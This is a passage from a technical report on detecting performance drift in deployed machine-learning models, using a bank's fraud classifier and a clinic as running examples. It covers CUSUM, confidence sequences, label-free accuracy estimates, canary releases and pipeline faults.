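Putting these together gives the approximation

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each observation after the change adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and a monitor with a run length of 100,000 raises an alert after accumulating $\ln(100{,}000)$, or 11.5 units. When $D$ is 0.0081, that takes about 1,425 predictions.

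| Error rate rises from 5% to | Average run length | Delay by the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100,000 | 1,425 | about 690 |
| 8% | 1,000,000 | 1,710 | about 970 |
| 15% | 100,000 | 164 | about 110 |

Detection time depends far more on the size of the change than on how rare false alarms must be. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 285 predictions, but a rise in the error rate to 15% takes about a ninth as long to detect as a rise to 8%. A single right-or-wrong verdict also provides little evidence. For a monitor that tracks 33 measurements per fragment of a language model's text, the paper on hallucinations estimates $D$ at about 3.5, more than 400 times the bank's figure.

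The table includes the last column because the formula is crude at the run lengths people use. Setting $b$ to 11.5 guarantees a run length of at least 100,000, but the actual run length is well over ten million. A closer approximation to the run length is $e^b/D_0$, where $D_0$ (here 0.0070) is the average amount by which a label lowers the score before the change, ignoring the floor. The delay is then about $(b-1)/D$. A bank that needs a run length of only 100,000 can therefore lower the threshold to about 6.5, or find the right value by simulation, and roughly halve the delay.

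The formula matters most as a limit. Gary Lorden, whose career Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*, asked in 1971 which monitor has the shortest worst-case delay among those with a given average run length. He showed that for very long run lengths no monitor can beat the formula, and that CUSUM matches it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that Moustakides later proved that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly. If the two distributions are known, no other algorithm will shorten the worst-case delay, so the bank would need more labels per day or more informative ones.

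Run lengths are measured in predictions, so how long they last in days depends on the traffic. With 10,000 labelled payments a day, a run length of 100,000 means one false alarm every ten days, and a delay of 1,425 payments is less than four hours. For the clinic with thirty scans a week, the same settings mean one false alarm every 64 years and a delay of 11 months. If the clinic accepted one false alarm a year, it could notice the same rise in about seven weeks.

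All these figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the bank knows the error rate both before and after the change. It seldom knows the rate after the change. A score designed for a rise to 8% still catches a rise to 15%, but at a threshold of 11.5 it takes about 270 predictions, compared with 164 for a score designed for 15%. It mostly misses a rise to 6%, because the score still tends to fall when the error rate is below 6.4%. Analysts can try many possible rates at once or average over them, as *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) mentions. A mistake about the rate before the change does more harm. If the model's normal error rate is 5.5% and the bank believes it is 5%, a threshold meant to give one false alarm every 100,000 predictions on average will give one about every 20,000.

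*KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to track a fairness gap between patient groups in clinical risk models, with three thresholds and 48 simulated runs. No threshold caught the change in every run. The monitor missed changes in one patient population while raising almost no false alarms, and caught every change in another but raised some false alarms. A threshold tuned on one population could not be trusted on the other, and the paper recommends no default.

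### Confidence bounds for continuous monitoring

CUSUM needs a description of the change it is looking for. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which first appeared in 2021, ask only whether the model's risk has risen by more than a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$. Their rule compares two cautious estimates:

$$\text{raise an alert when}\quad L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$$

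The analyst computes $U_0$, an upper confidence bound on the original risk, once from labelled reference data. The monitor updates $L_t$, a lower confidence bound on the current risk, with each new label. It raises an alert only when the lowest plausible value for the current risk is too high compared with the highest plausible value for the original risk.

An ordinary confidence bound would fail here for the same reason as the daily test. When the two researchers recomputed a standard 90% bound as data came in, up to 1,000 observations, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. They therefore use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability, however often anyone checks them. Herbert Robbins and colleagues pioneered the idea, according to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*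 (2023).

One way to build such a sequence is through an imaginary bet. For every candidate error rate $m$, a gambler starts with €1 and bets that mistakes are more frequent than $m$. After $t$ labels the gambler has

$$K_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets the size of each bet and may depend only on earlier labels. If the true error rate is $m$ or lower, the odds never favour the gambler, and the chance of ever turning €1 into €40 is at most one in 40. So if the gambler does reach €40, the analyst can rule out $m$ with a 2.5% chance of error. $L_t$ is the smallest error rate that the analyst has not yet ruled out.

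Let $\delta_0$ be the chance that $U_0$ is below the true original risk, and $\delta_1$ the chance that $L_t$ is ever above the true current risk. If the risk has not risen by more than $\varepsilon$, the monitor can raise an alert only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta=\delta_0+\delta_1$, however long the monitor runs. Usually, $\delta_0=\delta_1=\delta/2$.

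The rule needs labels for the live cases, though they may come late or in batches. It also assumes that cases are independent. The loss must have a fixed maximum, as a right-or-wrong score does, which excludes unlimited financial losses. The live data may keep drifting, but the simple betting bound then no longer applies. The monitor must instead use a different confidence sequence and track the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began.

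In their experiments, the rule largely ignored harmless changes, which the tests on inputs could not do. They trained a network on handwritten digits, set the rule to tolerate a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate, and then fed the network altered digits, including some that were blurred, overlaid with a zigzag, or moved to one side. Only the moved digits consistently set off an alert, although a person would find them the easiest to read. When they added artificial fog of three densities to photographs of objects, only the densest fog consistently set off an alert.

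Because $U_0$ is a cautious estimate of the original risk, the monitor can miss small increases in errors. In a simulated problem with 1,000 reference cases and a tolerance of five percentage points, $U_0$ was about 2.5 points above the measured risk, so the error rate had to rise by about 7.5 points before an alert was likely. The bank would have the same problem. If it measures an error rate of 5% on 1,000 payments and uses Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound, then $U_0=0.05+\sqrt{\ln(40)/2000}$, or 9.3%. A rise to 8% would then probably never be noticed, even with a tolerance of zero. With 10,000 payments, $U_0$ falls to 6.4%. The researchers recommend tighter bounds that account for how much the losses vary, but no bound makes up for a very small reference sample.

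### Comparing the two guarantees

The CUSUM score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, except that the score cannot fall below zero. If the candidate error rate is 5% and the true rate is 8%, the gambler's best bet multiplies the money by 1.6 after each mistake and by 0.968 after each correct answer. The logarithms of those factors, 0.470 and −0.032, are exactly the steps of the CUSUM score. Keeping the score at or above zero is equivalent to topping the gambler up to €1 whenever the money falls below that amount. With endless top-ups, a chance run of mistakes will eventually carry the score over any threshold, so CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm at some point. A gambler who gets no top-ups has a chance below $\delta$ of ever raising one, but has to win back earlier losses after the model gets worse.

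If the change is present from the start, monitoring the running risk takes about as long to detect it as CUSUM does. Suppose $U_0+\varepsilon$ is 6% and the error rate is 8% from the first day. An approximation in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay of about 1,600 predictions at best, with $\delta_1$ at 2.5%. But if the model first makes 100,000 predictions at an error rate of 5%, the running risk needs another 50,000 predictions at 8% to reach 6%. No confidence bound can shorten that wait, because the average is still below the threshold. CUSUM would still take about 1,425 predictions to detect the increase.

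Zhang and colleagues also measured delays, using one labelled case per time step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600 and the Podkopaev–Ramdas rule raised an alert at about step 800, although the researchers allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm. In another, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alert came at about step 530. (Their own method shortens these waits by adding machine-made labels, which belong with the question of what to do when true labels are scarce.)

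Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the current risk instead of the average by using the gambler's money itself as the alert signal. Their worst-case delay still grows in proportion to the time before the change. They can make the monitor forget old data, which speeds up detection but raises the chance of a false alarm.

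Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a conversion, going back to Lorden, that starts a new test at every prediction and raises an alert as soon as any of the tests does. The delay no longer depends on when the change comes, but the guarantee weakens to an average run length of at least $1/\delta$. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, keep the stronger guarantee by giving later tests smaller and smaller shares of $\delta$. The extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. At the bank's rate of evidence, a change after 100,000 predictions would add about 1,400 predictions to the wait, far fewer than 50,000.

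An average run length gives only a limited guarantee about false alarms. With a CUSUM average run length of 100,000 predictions, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 is about 10%. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) warns that the average doesn't rule out bad behaviour early on. A monitor that raised an alert immediately half the time and otherwise waited for 200,000 predictions would have the same average. The average run length also covers only the time to the first false alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that monitoring which restarts after each alert needs a separate guarantee on the rate of false alarms.

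If a bank runs 200 monitors on models that never get worse, daily tests at the 5% level produce ten false alarms a day on average. With $\delta$ at 5%, the Podkopaev–Ramdas rule produces at most ten on average over the whole life of the system, provided that nobody restarts the monitors. This stronger guarantee is worth a longer wait for detection if an alert leads straight to an expensive step such as withdrawing a product. If an alert just takes an analyst an hour to check, CUSUM is probably the better choice.

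### When the target is rare

Some monitors judge individual requests instead of an error rate, for example to find the few that are malicious. Suppose that 1,000,000 requests arrive in a day and ten are malicious. The monitor flags 99% of malicious requests and only 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. It will flag about ten malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged request is malicious is

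$$\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.001\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1%. This is the *base-rate problem*: when the target is rare enough, false alarms outnumber true alerts even if the monitor is seldom wrong about any single request.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% hardly helps, because it finds only one more malicious request every ten days and doesn't reduce the 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001%. A second check on the flagged requests is an easier way to get close to that ratio. If it forwards 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, investigators receive nine true alerts and ten false ones. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two classifiers that learned from the same examples may well flag the same harmless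 requests.

### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

If each of those 1,010 alerts takes ten minutes to examine, the day's alerts would take 168 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. An investigator who dismisses every alert unread will be right 99% of the time but will let the ten malicious requests through. *Alert fatigue* is when people who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them or switch them off.

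Papers on monitoring mention this effect more often than they measure it. Singh describes engineers who ignore or disable their drift monitors, and Martin and colleagues worry about staff who follow alerts on patients, but neither paper includes observations of people who received the alerts. The clearest case is still the sepsis model at the University of Michigan. When the hospital switched off the alerts that had overwhelmed its nurses, it also lost any correct warnings.

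## What can be known when the right answers come late or never?

The monitors in the previous section count mistakes, so they need labels for live cases. If the labels are months away or will never come, a monitor can use only the inputs and the model's outputs, and pure concept drift changes neither.

Suppose the bank processes 10,000 payments a day. Of these, 500 are small payments at petrol stations, and the model gives each a 1% chance of fraud. That estimate is correct in May. In June, a gang's fraudulent payments replace some of the honest ones, but they have the same features and the daily total stays at 500.

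| Small petrol-station payments per day | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 |
| Average fraud score | 1% | 1% |
| Flagged by the model | 0 | 0 |
| Actually fraudulent | 5 | 200 |
| Share the model gets wrong | 1% | 40% |

The bank can compute only the first three rows immediately, and they are the same in both months. A label-free monitor that raises alerts on 5% of days in May will therefore also raise them on 5% of days in June. A better algorithm or more unlabelled data cannot increase the June rate without also increasing the May rate.

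Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this limit. Even someone who knows both the old labelled distribution and the new input distribution perfectly can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions determine the current $p(y|x)$. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about the kind of drift, and can give wrong answers if the drift is of another kind.

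Estimates of a model's error rate can differ widely depending on what caused its inputs to change. For example, a clinic's model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever. At first, 10% of patients have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of those with flu and 20% of the others. This means 26% of patients have a fever, and the model is wrong for 20% of patients. Later, half of the patients have a fever. If flu has become more common but its symptoms have not changed (label shift), half of the patients must now have flu, and the error rate is still 20%. If the clinic has instead started sending some patients without a fever to a pharmacist (covariate shift), flu is as likely as before among patients with a fever and among those without, and the error rate is 36%. The model's inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell which error rate is right without knowing the cause.

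### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. The average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy for many neural networks, whose confidences often stop matching real frequencies on new data. Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called *average thresholded confidence*, which works as follows:

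1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled reference data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the reference cases exceed, say 0.72.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new data as the share of cases above 0.72. If 84% of them are, the estimate is 84%.

The method assumes only that the share of cases below the threshold rises and falls with the share of errors, not that the cases below the threshold are the ones the model gets wrong.

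Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text collections with artificial changes, such as blur, and natural ones, such as photographs gathered later by other researchers. They first rescaled the confidences to match the accuracy on reference data. In most tests the estimate was off by an average of one to five percentage points. For natural changes to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 when average confidence was used as the estimate. The average error rose to 7 to 18 points when the new data contained subgroups missing from the training data, such as dog breeds the model had not been trained on. In a simplified problem they analysed mathematically, narrowing the range of one input made the method overestimate accuracy, which is more dangerous in a monitor than underestimating it.

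The method's successors share its limit. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents MOVAL, which also learns a setting on labelled data and applies it unchanged to new data. The setting remained informative when the scanner, imaging protocol or site changed, but the paper describes MOVAL as a practical monitoring aid that cannot ensure safety under arbitrary drift. In the petrol-station fraud case, both methods would estimate the same accuracy for June as for May.

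### Predicting errors with a second model

The bank could train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong, instead of relying on the first model's own confidence. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) developed this idea at J.P. Morgan in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They argue that predicting errors can be easier than predicting the right answers, since the second model may only have to recognise a few groups of cases that the first handles badly.

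The second model's predictions are too crude to replace the actual error in each case, so the method uses them only to sort cases into two groups. One threshold sets which actual errors count as high, and another sets how large a predicted error must be for the second model to flag a case. Using labelled reference data, the analyst searches for the pair of thresholds that catches the most high-error cases while keeping wrong flags below a fifth of all flags.

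Suppose the second model flags 6% of the reference payments, 5% correctly and 1% wrongly. Later it flags 12% of live payments. If wrong flags still make up at most 1% of payments, at least 11% of live payments have a high error, compared with the 5% that it correctly flagged before. The monitor allows for chance in both figures, using a confidence sequence for the live data, and raises an alert if the live figure is still higher.

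The method assumes that wrong flags are no more common among live cases than in the reference data. If that holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The guarantee does not cover missed detections, because the calculation leaves out errors among cases that the second model does not flag, which would include the June frauds.

In their own experiments, where they had labels to check it, the assumption failed for about half of the changes, though often by less than one percentage point. With a few thousand reference cases, the margins allowed for chance are wider than that, so such small violations should seldom cause a false alarm.

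The first large experiment used four datasets on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. Amoukou and colleagues removed groups from the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one input, and gradually brought them back during monitoring. The second models predicted errors weakly, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation. Even so, the monitor found 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alerts were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors, found 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false. A change counted as harmful if the same kind of test would have raised an alert when given the true errors, so these figures measure how closely the method matches a monitor with labels.

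The monitor did less well on natural changes. For each US state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor found 48% of the harmful changes, and 2% of its alerts were false. The researchers counted any increase in the error rate as harmful, so many of the missed changes may have been small. In others, the relation between people's characteristics and their incomes probably changed, which a second model trained in one state cannot detect in another.

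### Checking whether other models agree

Many different models can fit the same old data about equally well. If they also agree on the new data, the old data have probably settled the answers there. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and the model in use may be one of them. D3M, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, turns this idea into a monitor with three stages:

1. *Train.* The developers fit a neural network whose last layer holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. Drawing from that distribution gives many alternative sets of predictions. The average prediction serves as the model in use.
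2. *Calibrate.* They take a small sample of reference inputs, say 50, and find the alternative that differs from the model in use on the largest share of them. Repeating this with many samples shows how large the maximum disagreement usually is.
3. *Deploy.* The monitor collects 50 live inputs and computes the same maximum. If only 10% of the reference samples had a maximum above 12%, and the live one is 20%, it raises an alert.

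An earlier method, Detectron, trains a new model to disagree with the deployed one as much as possible on each batch of live data, so it needs the original training data. D3M avoids this retraining and does not need to store sensitive records. But its alternative models differ only in the last layer, so they mostly give the same answers. D3M therefore adjusts how spread out the answer probabilities are, then draws each answer at random according to its probability. As a result, the disagreement it measures partly reflects ordinary lack of confidence.

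They compared several methods on three changes that were known to make models worse. Every method had a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Change | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Newly collected photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
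| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

Detecting a change in tissue slides with ten cases is impressive, and a small clinic could use such a monitor. The heart results are less dependable, because D3M detected the change less often with 20 patients (25%) than with ten, and its detection rate varied widely across the ten repetitions. The old-versus-new classifier did best on the heart data with 50 patients, but it would also raise an alert for a harmless change in the patient population.

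To test for unnecessary alerts, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell on data from later half-years, and D3M raised few alerts compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the live data, performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the drop.

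The theoretical guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M that searches all models with a low error on the old data. It also assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed, which excludes concept drift. Even then, the method can fail, however many cases it is given, if the model in use is poorly trained. The alternatives may disagree with that model as much on the old data as on the new, and the chance of detecting harm is then no better than roughly the false-alarm rate. Training the original model well makes this less likely.

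Amoukou and colleagues raise the opposite objection to disagreement methods. Even if the model in use is perfectly correct on the new data, a flexible enough set of alternatives will include one that matches it on the old data and contradicts it on the new. In their test on health-survey data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful changes, but 60% of its alerts were false. Their own method detected 74%, and 4% of its alerts were false. Some of that gap may come from how they ran Detectron, since it also raised an alert on 88% of batches of 1,000 cases drawn before any change had begun, which a correctly calibrated test should not do. They did not test D3M.

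### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

The three methods so far use no live labels, and none of them can detect pure concept drift. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring*, by Zhang and colleagues, needs a few live labels. A second model supplies a *proxy label* for every case, and people find the true labels for a small random sample. The monitor uses this sample to measure how far wrong the proxy labels are and corrects its risk estimate accordingly.

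Let $\tilde y$ be a proxy label and $y$ a true one. With $N$ unlabelled cases and $n$ labelled ones, the estimated risk is

$$\hat R=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j)}_{\text{proxy error, unlabelled cases}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\Big]}_{\text{correction, labelled cases}}$$

Suppose the second model contradicts the fraud classifier on 6% of 10,000 unlabelled payments. Investigators check 200 others and find that the classifier is wrong on 18 (9%), while the second model contradicts it on ten (5%). The proxy labels therefore understate the error rate by four percentage points, and adding these to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

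The estimate is right on average however poor the proxy labels are, because any systematic mistake in them appears in both terms and cancels out. This also holds under concept drift. If the second model fails to recognise the gang's new trick, the gap between true and proxy errors grows in the labelled sample, and the estimate rises with it.

Being right on average does not make a single estimate precise, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The variance of the estimate is

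$$\frac{s_d^2}{n}+\frac{s_u^2}{N}$$

where $s_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between true and proxy error on the labelled cases, and $s_u^2$ is the variance of the proxy error on the unlabelled ones. If the ten payments that the second model disputed are all among the 18 real mistakes, the difference is 1 for eight payments and 0 for the other 192. The formula gives 0.0384/200 + 0.0564/10,000, or about 0.000198, and the standard error is its square root, 1.4 percentage points. The 10,000 unlabelled payments contribute only 3% of the variance, so adding more of them would hardly help. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many true labels.

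| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 true labels alone | 9.0% | 5.0–13.0% |
| Corrected proxy, all ten disputed payments are real mistakes | 10.0% | 7.2–12.8% |
| Corrected proxy, five of the ten are real mistakes | 10.0% | 5.9–14.1% |
| The same, with the proxy at 42% weight | 9.4% | 5.7–13.2% |

If the classifier's usual error rate is 5%, the second row is clear evidence that the classifier has got worse, while the labels alone leave some doubt. In the third row, the proxy is so poor that including it makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the proxy terms by a weight calculated from earlier data. These ranges suit a single check. A monitor that checks continually needs the wider bounds of a confidence sequence. With those bounds, it has the same guarantee against false alarms as the Podkopaev–Ramdas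 rule, however poor the proxy is.

The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the live ones, so the investigators' verdicts on flagged payments cannot serve as the labels.

In the two experiments from the previous section, adding 15 unlabelled cases to the labelled one at each step brought the alert forward modestly, from about step 800 to about 760 for the noisy images and from about step 530 to about 500 for the language model. A monitor that used no labels raised no alert during the image test. The gain was larger with a better second model. Across five language models tested as the source of proxy labels, the average alert time ranged from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with the strongest.

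### Separating a changed population from broken data

Label-free estimates can also fail because the recorded inputs are wrong. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls sharply, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a *join*, the step that matches users to their listening records, may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, and subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

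Existing estimators assume one explanation or the other. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to those old, labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which is right if the population has changed. *Optimal transport* matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old labels, which is right if only the records have changed. The researchers created each situation and measured how far the estimated F1 score was from the true one. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged subscribers who really leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags.)

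| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Under the wrong assumption, each method did worse than ignoring the change altogether. When both changes occurred together, neither was any use.

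*Counterfactual model testing* reproduces a software fault and a shift in the inputs together, using old data with known labels. The method needs records of how the software produced each input, such as whether a join succeeded or how old a stored table was. Suppose a failed currency conversion turns every foreign amount into zero, and foreign payments have also risen from 10% to 30% of all payments since May. The analyst takes the labelled payments from May, sets the foreign amounts to zero, weights the foreign payments so that they make up 30% of the total, runs the model and scores its answers against the labels.

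Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of domestic payments, 5% of foreign payments with correct amounts and 20% of foreign payments with zeros instead. The estimated error rate is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. Repeating the estimate with the correct amounts gives 2.2%, so repairing the conversion would remove 4.5 percentage points of error. If the analyst had kept May's mix of payments, the repair would have seemed to remove only 1.5 points, and engineers might have left it until later.

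The weights must come from inputs that the fault did not affect, and people who look alike on those inputs must still behave as before. In tests on 12 public datasets with missing inputs, the average error of the estimated F1 score was 0.026 with both steps, 0.040 with importance weighting and 0.048 with no adjustment. For loan defaults, however, one of the simpler estimates of F1 was slightly more accurate than the combined method. The population step made estimates of what a repair would gain more accurate in every combination that Leest and colleagues reported.

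They also followed the subscription model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6 a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and a less obvious error in the payment categories mattered more. In week 8 the estimate missed a sharp fall in the model's performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled within a week, and neither the known faults nor the inputs used for weighting explained the drop in performance. The researchers planted the faults themselves and, in the main tests, assumed that engineers had identified them correctly, so the method still needs testing on real failures.

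### What labels cost and what assumptions cost

If investigators spend ten minutes on each payment, checking 200 random payments a day takes 33 hours of work, or about four full-time staff. The CUSUM monitor from the previous section, set to one false alarm per 100,000 labels, would then raise a false alarm about every 500 days. It would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% within a day, and a rise to 8% in three and a half days. These delays don't depend on the kind of drift, unlike those of a label-free method.

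The petrol-station fraud adds 195 errors a day. If the classifier's overall error rate was 5% before, it becomes about 7%, and a monitor designed to detect a rise to 8% would need around 1,400 labels, or a week's worth, to detect the change. During that week, more than a thousand extra frauds would go through. An investigator who happened to check 20 small petrol-station payments would find about eight frauds in a little over three hours. Reserving some labels for each type of payment is therefore a precaution that takes little work, but it helps only if the problem falls within one of the chosen types. The labelling must also be repeated, because labels go out of date. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) counts every audit request as a label, and measures how quickly fresh labels can replace stale evidence after drift.

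Trusting an assumption requires almost nothing of the bank from day to day, but the bank gets no warning when the assumption fails. The estimates still look normal, and the losses continue until labels or complaints arrive. The bank also can't check the assumption without labels. Amoukou and colleagues could report that their assumption failed half of the time only because they had the labels.

Some labels cannot be obtained sooner by adding staff, because nobody can find out today whether a subscriber will leave next month or a borrower will default next year. When the outcome is known, it gives the correction for the month in which the prediction was made. Applying that correction to the current month assumes that the gap between true and proxy errors has stayed the same, so even prediction-powered monitoring then relies on an assumption about drift. An expert's opinion is available sooner,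 but it is another proxy unless someone later compares it with the outcome.

An alert from any of these label-free methods, like an alert on inputs, is a reason to collect labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* recommends manual review or extra labelling if the estimated performance drops below an acceptable level, if confidence scores disagree strongly, or if the estimated mix of answers moves far from the reference. These triggers all use unlabelled data, so the petrol-station fraud would set off none of them. The bank therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of payments, even in months without alerts.

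## Why do faults in the surrounding system go unnoticed?

The bank can estimate the model's average error rate from a random sample of labelled payments, but a serious fault that affects one payment in a hundred barely changes that average. Such faults are often in the software around the model, which prepares its inputs, runs it and delivers its answers.

Faults in the surrounding system were for years the usual cause of failure in one of Google's largest machine-learning systems. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience and found that most outages had more to do with spreading the work over many machines than with machine learning. Huyen (2022), in *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports that 60 of the 96 failures were not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36 (38%) that were. McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer,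 puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% in her talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, presumably by a narrower definition. She lists badly checked releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems as the usual causes.

That history covers one system at one company, but newer services have similar problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Infrastructure, configuration and code bugs caused 73% of the severe incidents. In 10.7% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was poor answers from a service that reported no error.

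### Checking the data before the model uses them

Engineers can catch many broken inputs with a *schema*, a description of what each input should look like. For the fraud model, it might require an amount between €0.01 and €50,000, a country code from a fixed list, and a merchant type for at least 99% of payments. A program checks each batch against the schema and raises an alert if something doesn't fit. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that such checks deserve as much attention as improving algorithms, because input errors can cancel out the gains from better algorithms.

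If the currency-conversion job writes zero for every foreign amount, the range check catches the error at the first foreign payment. But if the job leaves Japanese amounts in yen, a ¥5,000 meal is recorded as €5,000, which is within the range. Only a test on the distribution of amounts would catch that error. According to Huyen, internal errors like these cause a large percentage of the apparent data shift on monitoring dashboards.

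A schema also can't detect *training–serving skew*, a difference between how the bank computes an input for training and how it computes the same input for live payments. For example, the total a card has spent in the past 24 hours might come from complete records during training, but from an hour-old table in the live system. Both totals look normal, but the live one omits the last hour's payments, so it is too low when a thief is spending fast.

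To find where the live code differs from the training code, engineers store the values the live model received, recompute them for the same payments with the training code, and compare each pair. A change in customers can't cause a mismatch, because both values describe the same payment. If the live code gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, checking 3,000 payments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

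The same faulty data can cause an obvious failure in one program and a hidden one in another. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, changed the permissions on a database. The change duplicated entries in a file that the company's bot-detection system uses, doubling the file's size (Cloudflare, 2025). ilert's *Postmortem Library* reports that the file then exceeded a fixed limit and newer servers returned error pages, while older servers kept running but gave requests a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked suspected bots also turned away real visitors. A check for duplicate rows could have stopped the file before it reached any server. Cloudflare has since built a tool that releases configuration and data files gradually, watches for trouble and reverses the change automatically.

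### Releasing a change to a few users first

Cloudflare's tool extends an older practice, the *canary release*, from programs to data files. In a canary release, engineers send a small part of the traffic to a new version for a limited time, compare it with the old version, and continue only if the new one does no worse. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, the new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. Far fewer users are affected than in a full release, but the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. Engineers see the 20% failure rate only if they count errors separately for each version.

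Canary releases also avoid a weakness of the tests on inputs and outputs, which cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in the software. If the bank assigns payments to versions at random, both versions receive the same mix of customers at the same time. Suppose the old version flags 2% of payments and the new one 4%. With 500 of 10,000 daily payments going to the new version, the difference would probably be clear within two days, long before most labels arrive, though it would not show which version was right. Comparing this week's figures with last week's would give weaker evidence because, as Google points out, time is one of the biggest sources of change.

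A canary release can only catch faults that show up in its measurements. Google's example relies on web error codes, which a model doesn't produce when it gives wrong answers. The trial may also be too short to include the situation that triggers a fault. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, so most need some other defence.

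After release, engineers can keep sending cases with known answers through the live system. A typical fraud model gives the same input the same score every time, so a single changed score reveals a fault. (Test payments must not reach the real card network. Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge actual customers.) But a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so detecting a fall in its success rate takes many questions.

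### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models (including Sonnet, Opus and Haiku), was already using benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that got past all of them.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September; rollout complete on 18 September |
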